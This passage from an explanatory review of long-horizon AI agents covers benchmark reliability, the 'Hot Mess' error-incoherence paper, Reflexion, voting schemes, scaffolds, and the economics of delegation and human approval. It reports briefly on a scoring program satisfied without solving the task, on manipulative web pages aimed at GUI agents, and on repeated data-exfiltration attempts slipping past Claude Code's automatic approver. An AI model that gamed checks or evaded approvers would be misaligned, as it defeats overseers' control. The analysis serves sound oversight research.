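| MiniMax M2.5 | 95% | 93% | 84% | 83% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 94% | 84% | 82% | 0.87 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 95% | 82% | 81% | 0.84 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 91% | 91% | 77% | 69% | 0.73 |
| Mistral 24B | 73% | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.70 |
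| Qwen3 32B | 84% | 62% | 46% | 52% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 41% | 39% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 30B | 77% | 48% | 22% | 31% | 0.38 |
| Mistral Nemo | 49% | 15% | 15% | 12% | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 11% | 4% | 6% | 0.07 |
| Average | 76% | 60% | 51% | 53% | 0.59 |

Every model did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest, and the ranking of some models changed. Qwen3 32B led Mistral 24B by 11 points on the shortest tasks and trailed it by nine on the longest. A user who chose between them using a test of short tasks would have picked the weaker model for long tasks.

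Another reversal that Khanal and colleagues emphasize is less certain. They rank GLM-4.5 Air first on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest, using a second set of success rates for the same study. Its lead on the shortest tasks is one percentage point, well within the margin of error, and in the figures above it is fourth in both bands. Every number in the second set is a multiple of 1/99, so the set may count a single outcome for each of the 99 tasks in a band instead of averaging three runs. In both sets, GLM's success rate fell more from the shortest tasks to the longest than those of the other three leading models.

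Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, but their study gives little support for this as a general pattern. They assume that tasks in the 30-to-120-minute band have about four times as many steps as the shortest ones. Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 77 per cent of the shortest tasks, should then have succeeded on $0.77^4$, or 35 per cent, of the longer ones. It succeeded on 22 per cent, but eight of the ten models did better than this formula predicts.

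The drop in performance on longer tasks depended heavily on the type of work. Averaged over the ten models, partial completion fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, and only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Khanal and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of actions required. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, since a model can read a long report in one step, while a software task that takes a person as long needs 15 to 25.

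The study's "variance amplification factor" is less informative than its name suggests. It divides the variance of success on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones. It was above 2.3 for the four best models and below 1.3 for the rest, which Khanal and colleagues present as a sign of capability. But the variance of a pass-or-fail result with success rate $p$ is $p(1-p)$, so the factor largely restates the success rates. Qwen3 32B succeeded on 72.7 per cent of the tasks in the two shorter bands and 48.8 per cent in the two longer ones. Those figures alone give a ratio of 1.26, which matches the study's reported value. The factor also does not show whether an agent gets the same result twice, because it is defined as variance across tasks.

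The "meltdown onset point" is meant to detect when an agent's behaviour breaks down. It measures the entropy, or disorder, of the tools used in the last five calls and raises an alarm when this exceeds 1.711 bits, which requires at least four different tools. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests could therefore set off the alarm while working normally. An agent stuck repeating a single tool, as those of 2023 often were, would not set it off, because its entropy would be zero. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the highest "meltdown" rates on the longest tasks, at 19 and 13 per cent. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to ambitious strategies that became unmanageable, but the two models may simply have used a wider range of tools. Khanal and colleagues do not report how well the alarm agrees with human judgements.

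### "The Hot Mess of AI"

An agent that fails a task in three runs may have made the same mistake three times or three different ones. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference. Their larger purpose was to study whether a very capable AI might fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting as a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

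They used a standard way of dividing a predictor's error:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. They define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}.$$

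Error-incoherence ranges from 0, for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, for a model whose errors come entirely from variation between runs and cancel out on average.

For coding tasks, they scored a passed test as 1 and a failed test as 0, and measured error as the squared distance from 1. If a model passes a test with probability $p$, its average error is $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which here equals $p$, the chance that a test that failed in one run would pass in another. The three invented agents at the start of this section would score 0.9, 0.8 and 0, where the 0 means that the agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks counts as perfectly coherent.

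### Reasoning length and model size

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question in most of their experiments. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks covered science questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. On average, variance accounted for a larger share of a model's error the longer the model reasoned or acted.

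Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. To account for this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length for that question. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but error-incoherence was clearly higher in the group with longer reasoning. Software runs with more actions than usual showed the same difference.

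This still doesn't prove that long reasoning makes a model erratic. When the experimenters gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A model may write more than usual because it is already having trouble. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* also suggests that a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long one can justify more. Answers would then vary more as the reasoning got longer because of the questions, whichever model was answering.

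The results for model size are weaker. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

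RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. With Gemma3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. He also argued that the small models in the imitation experiment had a high bias because they lacked ability, and that this bias is therefore not evidence about models that pursue a wrong goal.

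### Disputes over "incoherence"

RobertM's main objection is that the definition would count a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth as almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever makes a mistake, and would count a broken model that always gives the same answer as perfectly coherent. The formula for coding tests shows why this happens, since a model's error-incoherence on a test rises from 0.5 to 0.99 when its pass rate improves from 50 to 99 per cent.

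For this reason, the measure is useful for describing the errors a model still makes but is of little use for judging how dangerous or dependable the model is. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI would probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A large share of variance cannot establish that by itself, because a small remaining bias could still do serious harm. They also chose tasks with clear right answers and, in their view, well-specified goals, where one would expect little systematic pursuit of a wrong goal.

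In a reply to RobertM, the research team accepted some of this criticism. They conceded that the writing, especially in the accompanying blog post, overstated what the results imply for AI alignment, and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. They proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" where the abstract RobertM quoted had "incoherence".

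The distinction matters for agents because error-incoherence compares separate runs, while an agent loses its plan within a single run. An agent that forgot its goal at step 50 in every run, and then made the same mistake, would have an error-incoherence of 0. Another agent could follow a sensible plan throughout each run but have a high error-incoherence because it chose a different plan each time and only some of them worked. The LessWrong post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes the related complaint that the single figure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Because the figure doesn't separate them, a developer still has to read the runs to decide which remedy to try.

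## Methods that keep a plan intact for longer

The right remedy depends on the fault. An agent that has lost track of its goal needs a reminder, while one that has missed an error needs external feedback to identify it.

### Plans, summaries and fresh starts

The simplest way to keep an agent from losing its goal is to make it reread a file containing the goal, the plan and the progress so far. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version from Salesforce. At the start of every session and after every compaction, the agent reads a short progress file, the decisions its human supervisor has already made, and the plan. The scaffold will not end a session until the agent has rewritten the progress file. In the first Vending-Bench, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a summary every day but never read one. Nijkamp and colleagues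 did not test their agent without the files. Chen's experiment provides better evidence for restating instructions, because GLM-5.1 stopped breaking a rule once the rule was back in its summary.

Summaries also keep a long history within the context window, but preventing overflows may not help much. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran Qwen3.8-27B on 45 hard software tasks in three scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent never shortens the history, and in one run 11 of its 45 attempts ended because the context window was full. Claude Code and OpenCode, which compact the history automatically, lost at most one attempt this way. Mini-SWE-agent still completed about as many tasks as the others (17 and 18 in its two runs), because most of its overflows came on tasks that the other scaffolds also failed. Better context management can help more when the window is small. Liu and Han cite an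 experiment in which it nearly doubled a small model's score with a 20,000-token window.

External memory can also return outdated facts. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, cites a benchmark in which later information revises earlier facts. Seven systems, some with external memory, averaged only 27.9 per cent on it.

A scaffold can also give part of the work to a fresh sub-agent, whose history contains no mistakes to imitate. But the sub-agent has only the information in its instructions, and in 2023 one of METR's agents researched the wrong student for this reason. Nijkamp and colleagues therefore require a written brief that states the goal, the constraints and the files to read. They also have a model that has not seen the agent's conversation review the plan and the evidence before an expensive experiment begins. In one case, the reviewer found a way to satisfy a task's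 scoring program without solving the task.

### Reflexion

Starting afresh also discards what the agent could have learned from its mistakes. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) keeps those lessons without retraining the model or carrying over the rest of the history. After a failed attempt, the model reads the trajectory and writes a short note about what went wrong. The scaffold then resets the task and adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt, keeping at most the last three notes.

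In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took the mug from a desk that also held a lamp, then went to another desk and failed to use the lamp there. It wrote a note planning to return to the first desk and find the lamp before the mug. The second attempt succeeded.

Over 12 rounds, Reflexion completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, 22 percentage points more than a ReAct agent that also started over but wrote no notes. The ReAct agent stopped improving after about six rounds, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain. However, a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeded, so the figure is closer to pass@12 than to an ordinary success rate. Reflexion also depends on being able to start again. A scaffold can reset a game, but it cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

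On WebShop, however, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improving and its notes were not useful. They concluded that the method fails on tasks that require a lot of varied exploration.

### Tests and other outside checks

Reflexion also has to detect that an attempt has failed. For programming problems, the model wrote its own unit tests, which run the code and compare its output with the expected output. Shinn and colleagues tried GPT-4 with and without each part of the method on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

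| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Notes without tests | 52% |
| Tests without notes | 60% |
| Notes and tests | 68% |

Without tests to show when its code was already correct, the model kept editing and made it worse. The differences are small, since eight points is only four problems.

Reflexion's results also depended on the quality of the tests the model wrote. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, only 1.4 per cent of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised accuracy from 80 to 91 per cent. On MBPP, another set, 16.3 per cent of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion lowered accuracy from 80 to 77 per cent.

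Better models may not remove the need for outside checks. According to Chen and colleagues, models that try to correct their reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably improve it and can make it worse. In one comparison they cite, GPT-3.5 answered 66 per cent of questions correctly and then fixed 26.8 per cent of its errors. The strongest model answered 94 per cent correctly but fixed only 16.7 per cent of its errors, perhaps because they were harder to find.

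### How often to check

Checks during a task save work because the agent has to repeat only the part that failed. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and attempts a 200-step task with a perfect check only at the end. Each attempt succeeds with probability $0.99^{200}$, or 13.4 per cent, so the agent needs about 7.5 attempts on average, or about 1,490 steps.

With a perfect check every 20 steps, each part succeeds with probability $0.99^{20}$, or 81.8 per cent, and takes 1.22 attempts on average. The ten parts together take about 245 steps and 12 checks. In general, a task of $n$ steps with a check every $m$ steps takes an average of

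$$\frac{n}{p^{m}}$$

steps, where $p$ is the step accuracy. Checking more often always reduces the number of steps, but the checks themselves cost something:

| Steps between checks | Average steps | Average checks | Total cost if one check costs as much as five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,493 | 7 | 1,530 |
| 40 | 299 | 7 | 336 |
| 20 | 245 | 12 | 306 |
| 10 | 221 | 22 | 332 |
| 1 | 202 | 202 | 1,212 |

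The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the agent never repairs an error before the check. It also assumes that the agent can return exactly to the last checkpoint, which is impossible after a payment, and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. If the agent nearly always gets one step wrong, as in Pushkin and Abbé's checkers puzzle, it may repeat that part indefinitely. A scaffold therefore needs a limit on attempts and another way to proceed, such as asking a person.

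An imperfect check can reject correct parts or accept wrong ones, and accepting wrong ones does more damage. If it rejects one correct part in ten, the average number of steps rises only from 245 to 272. If 1.4 per cent of accepted parts are wrong, the rate among programs that passed Reflexion's tests on HumanEval, all ten parts are right in 87 per cent of finished runs. At the 16.3 per cent rate found on MBPP, that share falls to 17 per cent, barely above the 13.4 per cent chance of success in a single run without checks.

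### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied error correction to every step of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models were reliable only up to five or six disks.

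The system, called MAKER, works as follows:

1. A fresh call to GPT-4.1-mini receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The scaffold discards the reply if it is in the wrong format or exceeds 750 tokens, because such replies are more often wrong.
4. The scaffold repeats the question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning position to the next call.

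Let $p$ be the chance that a single vote is right, and suppose that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. If an answer needs a lead of $k$ votes to win, the chance of completing all $s$ steps correctly is

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

At 99 per cent accuracy, a model that answered each step once would have almost no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes would raise the chance to 34 per cent, and requiring a lead of four would raise it to 99 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini made roughly one error in a thousand steps when its replies were short, so a lead of three was enough, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

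For a task of $s$ steps, the cost grows in proportion to $s \ln s$, only slightly faster than the number of steps. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, an answer needs a lead of two votes to give a 90 per cent chance of completing a thousand steps, and a lead of four for a million. The million-step task would cost about 2,000 times as much. Assigning several steps to each call would cost far more, because the votes have to match exactly and the chance of getting a whole series of moves right falls exponentially with its length.

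Voting can fail if the model tends to make the same mistake each time. In two trials on 10,000 sampled steps, GPT-4.1-mini got no step wrong in both. But during the full run, one step took 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding suspicious replies made this less common.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The prompt supplies a procedure that always works, the current position and previous move contain everything needed for the next move, and there is only one right answer to match. When Meyerson and colleagues added disks, the error rate also stayed about the same. They acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle too, but they wanted to test execution separately from the ability to devise a strategy. Programming suits the method less well because a programmer rarely knows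 every step in advance, and two good programs seldom match word for word. Voting also did not help with the hard moves in Pushkin and Abbé's puzzle.

### Ten days with a person on call

Nijkamp and colleagues had their agent reproduce a published result in reinforcement learning, a task without a known series of steps. According to that result, training collapses when the data come from a version of the model that is too far out of date, and a particular correction prevents the collapse.

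Over ten days, the scaffold woke the main agent 211 times. Each time, the agent read its files, decided what to do, assigned work to other sessions and wrote down the new state. It lost its context 47 times and continued from the files. It ran about 40 experiments and reproduced the result with models of two sizes. A person checked in once a day, and the agent referred 25 matters to them.

The run also suggests that written rules are less effective than rules the scaffold enforces. A worker session once ended before the job it was supposed to watch had finished, which left a computer idle. The agent added a rule against this to every brief, but it happened again. The scaffold then began blocking these sessions from ending while their jobs were running, and the problem did not recur.

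The system's own developers reported this single run, which had no comparison agent, and call it "an existence proof rather than a benchmark". Nobody knows how far the agent would have got without the person's answers. MAKER needed no help during its run because people had supplied the strategy beforehand, whereas the ten-day agent received some of its human guidance while it was working.

### Training on long tasks

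Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and it may be why reasoning models are less prone to repeat errors in their history. But long tasks are hard to train on because the reward usually comes only at the end. If an untrained model gets 80 per cent of steps right, it completes a five-step task about a third of the time and a 40-step task about once in 7,500 attempts. The model therefore has almost no successes to learn from on the longer task, and the reward for a success does not show which actions mattered.

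In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared tasks that had the same rules and reasoning but required different numbers of actions. They found that greater length alone made training unstable. Combining several steps into one action and dividing the goal into subgoals improved performance on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Models trained on the shortened tasks also did better on longer versions they had not practised.

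*h1* (2025) gives theoretical support for starting with short tasks. In its simplified model, the number of attempts needed to train directly on full-length tasks grows exponentially with length, and increasing the length gradually avoids this.

But skill on short tasks does not always carry over to longer ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small Qwen3 model learned four-step tasks perfectly from worked examples, then completed 25 per cent of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. On the eight-step tasks, it chose the right action only 69 per cent of the time after the fourth step, even with a correct history. Four such steps in a row would succeed about 22 per cent of the time, so this drop in accuracy explains most of the failures. Because the model was small and learned by imitation instead of reinforcement learning, the result narrows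 Kim and colleagues' finding but does not contradict it.

Training on longer runs can also teach an agent to continue when it should stop. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes agents that wrote a working script, then broke it while fixing a small formatting problem. On one easy task, a model trained on longer runs succeeded in three of eight attempts, while a model trained on shorter runs succeeded in five of eight. That difference could be due to chance, but the model trained on longer runs also took nearly twice as many turns.

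### Better models or better scaffolds?

Most of the progress since 2023 seems to have come from better models rather than better scaffolds. METR's estimated time horizons rose from minutes to hours even though its default scaffolds are fairly simple, and one is a basic ReAct loop. In February 2026, METR compared its scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither product seemed to give Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer horizon.

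Results on software problems also suggest that models matter more than scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that one scaffold, SWE-agent with tools, scored 49.0 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2 per cent with Claude Opus 4. Changing the scaffold made a smaller but still substantial difference to the older GPT-4o, which scored between 23.2 and 38.8 per cent.

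Liu and Han compared the effect of changing scaffolds with that of chance. On their 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model altered 26 per cent. None of the three scaffolds was consistently best across seven models, though the choice sometimes mattered for a particular model. On a larger set of tasks, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably in part because it did not continue replies that reached the length limit. Scaffolds had a clearer effect on cost, which varied up to fourfold for the same model.

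*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues the opposite. It cites results in which replacing SWE-agent with a general-purpose scaffold lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68 to 34 per cent and GPT-5's from 46 to 12 per cent. Both findings can be true if a badly suited scaffold greatly lowers a model's score but good scaffolds differ little. Liu and Han mention one scaffold that scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a full one.

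The contributions of the model and the scaffold are also hard to separate because developers can train models on trajectories from a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained this way lost up to 29 points when moved to another scaffold. An improvement that began in the scaffold can also later become part of the model. ReAct introduced written reasoning before each action through examples in the prompt, and reasoning models now learn to do this in training.

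## How reliable an agent must be before a task is handed over

Even a good model in a good scaffold sometimes fails, so anyone who uses an agent has to decide how much failure to accept. That depends on what the work would cost without the agent, how much damage a failure could do, and how likely someone is to catch it in time.

Suppose a person would do a task for $w$. Delegating it costs $c$ for the agent's run and $k$ for checking the result. The agent succeeds with probability $p$. If it fails, the check catches the failure with probability $d$, and the person then does the work for $w$. A failure that the check misses causes damage $D$. On average, delegation is cheaper if

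$$c + k + (1-p)\,[\,d\,w + (1-d)\,D\,] < w,$$

which means that the agent needs a success rate of

$$p > 1 - \frac{w - c - k}{d\,w + (1-d)\,D}.$$

Suppose a person would do a task for $100. An agent's run costs $5, and a check that catches 90 per cent of its failures costs $15.

| Damage from an uncaught failure | Success rate needed | Longest task for an agent with a 60-minute horizon |
|---|---|---|
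| $1,000 | 58% | 47 minutes |
| $10,000 | 92.7% | 6.6 minutes |
| $100,000 | 99.2% | 41 seconds |

The last column assumes a constant hazard and an agent that completes half of its 60-minute tasks. A price of $100 is unrealistic for 41 seconds of work, but holding the costs fixed isolates the effect of damage.

The example also treats the person's work as perfect. If people make a $10,000 mistake in one task out of a hundred and nobody catches it, doing the task by hand costs $200 on average. The agent then needs a success rate of 84.7 per cent instead of 92.7.

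*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a more general model, in which people can fail and can choose how much effort to put into checking. In its basic form, a worker's best choice is to do the task by hand, to delegate and check, or to delegate without checking. The example has the same three options, and the best one depends on how often the agent succeeds. When the possible damage is $1,000, the person should do the work if the agent succeeds less than 58 per cent of the time, and delegate and check if it succeeds between 58 and about 98 per cent of the time. Above that, the person should delegate without checking, because failures are so rare that the $15 check costs more than it saves.

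The worker's best choice may be a bad one for the employer. An employee who would bear only $1,000 of a $10,000 loss has reason to use an agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, although the employer needs one that succeeds at least 92.7 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues show that a better AI can make results worse, because people who are poor at checking its work may delegate more to it.

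*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) compares an agent with a chat assistant rather than with a person. An agent that saves time can be somewhat less reliable than the assistant, but the acceptable gap shrinks as failures become more expensive. If the agent saves $80 per task, its success rate can be eight percentage points lower when a failure costs $1,000, but only 0.08 points lower when it costs $100,000.

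### When checking is cheap

If a check catches every failure, no damage occurs, and the agent only has to succeed often enough to pay for its runs and the checks, which in the example is 20 per cent of the time. If automatic tests can do the checking for $1, the required success rate falls to 6 per cent. An agent that fails 70 per cent of the time would then cut the average cost of the task from $100 to $76. This is why an unreliable agent can be useful for programming, provided the tests are thorough.

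When checking an agent's work takes nearly as much effort as doing it, even a perfect agent saves little. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, note that a person can be cheaper than an agent when high-stakes work needs close monitoring. Checking also involves more than reviewing the result. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and watched it work.

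### Drafts and consequential actions

Tomašev and colleagues argue for stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as sending an email, since a mistake in a draft does no harm until somebody sends it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action limits the corrections an agent can make later, so its full harm includes the effects of the steps that follow from it.

People may disagree about which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

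- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever is acting can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Under the third condition, a public message is irreversible even if the agent can delete it.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, treats committing a change to a code repository as reversible and sending a command to a chemical process as irreversible. But a commit can be hard to undo completely. Waghmare and Sufi found that the documented method for undoing a commit did not restore everything if the agent had made it in the middle of a merge. They also found that undoing an action can destroy other people's work. In one database test, deleting the agent's new table returned the database to its original state but erased a row that someone had added since.

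Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that they made up 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through the company's public API. The figure is approximate because Claude judged which actions were irreversible without a full view of the customers' systems.

The tools available to agents look riskier. Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of the 203 tools that can change something in their most severe class. These labels are drafts, and Sufi later reviewed a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. The reviewed rating matched the draft label for 75 tools and was more severe for 67. Both findings could be right if agents have many dangerous tools but seldom use them.

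### Approval at the irreversible step

If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, a run of 500 actions contains about four, few enough for a person to examine each one. Suppose an agent spends an hour preparing a payment and only the final transfer is irreversible. Earlier mistakes may waste the hour, but they do no further damage if the person notices them before the transfer.

In the example, a careful approval might catch 99 per cent of failures instead of 90 and cost $30 instead of $15. With $10,000 at stake, this lowers the required success rate from 92.7 to 67 per cent and raises the longest task for the agent with a 60-minute horizon from 6.6 to 34 minutes. With $100,000 at stake, the agent must still succeed 94 per cent of the time, which limits it to tasks of about five minutes.

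The approver needs enough information to recognize a mistake. The METR agent that researched the wrong student would have produced a plausible summary of the wrong person. A payment form can look correct even if the agent copied the details from the wrong invoice, so the approver also has to see the original request.

Approval also works only if the scaffold can identify the irreversible steps in advance. *Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1, calculated from a task's tools before the agent starts. This ratio could help a user plan approvals, although one large payment may matter more than hundreds of reversible edits. Adding an undo afterwards is difficult. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that few could reverse past decisions and fewer still could reverse outside effects, such as payments.

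### Reviewers who miss errors

A detection rate of 90 per cent is optimistic for errors that are not obvious. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The participants knew the tests covered only basic functions but fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 per cent.

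At that detection rate, the success rates in the first table rise to 87.6, 98.7 and 99.87 per cent. Ordinary work should be easier to check because some of its failures are visible, and participants readily noticed visible failures. The study also counted a defect as missed if someone noticed it but did not fix it.

The reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. A better check probably takes longer, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

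Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second group had only six people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If the effect is real, a more reliable agent could make its reviewers less careful. If an agent's success rate rose from 95 to 98 per cent while its reviewer's detection rate fell from 90 to 60 per cent, uncaught failures would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent of tasks.

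Huang and colleagues infer a much lower detection rate, about 9 per cent, for one clinician who read chest X-rays with AI help. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts' reports on every finding in 17 of 38 cases (44.7 per cent). The clinician matched them in 15 cases (39.5 per cent) with the AI, and the AI alone matched them in 14 (36.8 per cent). The inferred rate therefore rests on the one-case difference between the clinician with AI and the AI alone. Huang and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method, not a test of the model.

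Frequent requests for approval can also wear people out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those actions may have been harmless, but Anthropic also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. It built an automatic approver, which missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. The approver's stricter first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent, but it blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, compared with 0.4 per cent for the full system. Anthropic does not consider the system a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

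Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for newer users. They also interrupt it more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. A user who is monitoring the agent can stop a long run that is going wrong, but will usually notice a bad email only after the agent has sent it.

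### Errors that come together

An average failure rate does not show whether failures happen separately or all at once. If an agent handles a thousand invoices with a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, independent errors would spoil about five. If the agent interprets one instruction and applies that interpretation to every invoice, there may be a 0.5 per cent chance that it spoils all thousand. The average is the same in both cases, but a business that can absorb five spoiled invoices may not survive the loss of the whole batch.

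A reviewer may also miss the errors that the agent is most likely to make. Huang and colleagues cite research in which people relied on AI more for harder tasks and checked less carefully when work was complex or rushed. Suppose an agent fails on 2 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones, and its reviewer catches 95 per cent of the failures on easy tasks but only half of those on hard ones. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the reviewer catches only 54 per cent of all failures, less than the 72.5 per cent average of the two detection rates, because most failures occur on the hard tasks.

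If one reviewer catches 90 per cent of errors, adding a second who catches the same share raises the combined rate to 99 per cent only if the two miss errors independently. Two copies of the same model could easily miss the same errors.

### Attackers

An agent's success rate on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how it will perform under attack, because an attacker can look for the rare situations it handles badly. Rabanser and colleagues leave such attacks out of their reliability measures.

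Human supervision can reduce the danger without eliminating it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested manipulative web pages and found that supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks. But the supervisors concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the page.

Approval rules also have to cover the right actions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 29 recorded runs in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. A rule based on whether each action read or wrote data would have required approval for that action in 18 runs. Their own rule, which treated a web request as a possible leak once the agent had read data, would have required it in all 29. It added only nine approval requests across 1,209 runs without attacks. The replay cannot show whether a person would have refused approval.

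Attackers can also try again. The automatic approver for Claude Code missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 12 would have an even chance of getting at least one through. The system stops the agent and calls a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, which limits the attempts within a session.

### Damage without a clear price

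The required success rate depends heavily on the cost of a failure, which users often do not know. Estimating that cost from a typical failure can also be misleading. If 99 per cent of uncaught failures cost $1,000 and the rest cost $1 million, the average is $10,990. An agent then needs a success rate of 93.3 per cent, not the 58 per cent that would be enough if every uncaught failure cost $1,000.

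Some damage, such as an injury or the exposure of medical records, has no agreed price. A user can instead set a hard limit on failures that cause such damage, as Rabanser and colleagues do for safety. They cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours and a limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 for the strictest level of an industrial safety standard.

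If a check caught 90 per cent of the agent's failures and a user applied the industrial limit to the rest, the agent would need to succeed 99.99 per cent of the time. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a 60-minute horizon would meet this only on tasks that take a person about half a second. Such work therefore needs much better checks, or a system that prevents the agent from taking the dangerous action.

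### Levels of autonomy

Several proposals sort agents by how much they may do alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for controlling undersea equipment. It adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which describe the user's role. Zheng and colleagues also use five levels, but theirs describe what an organization allows the agent to do.

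| Level | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Agent's permission (Zheng and colleagues) |
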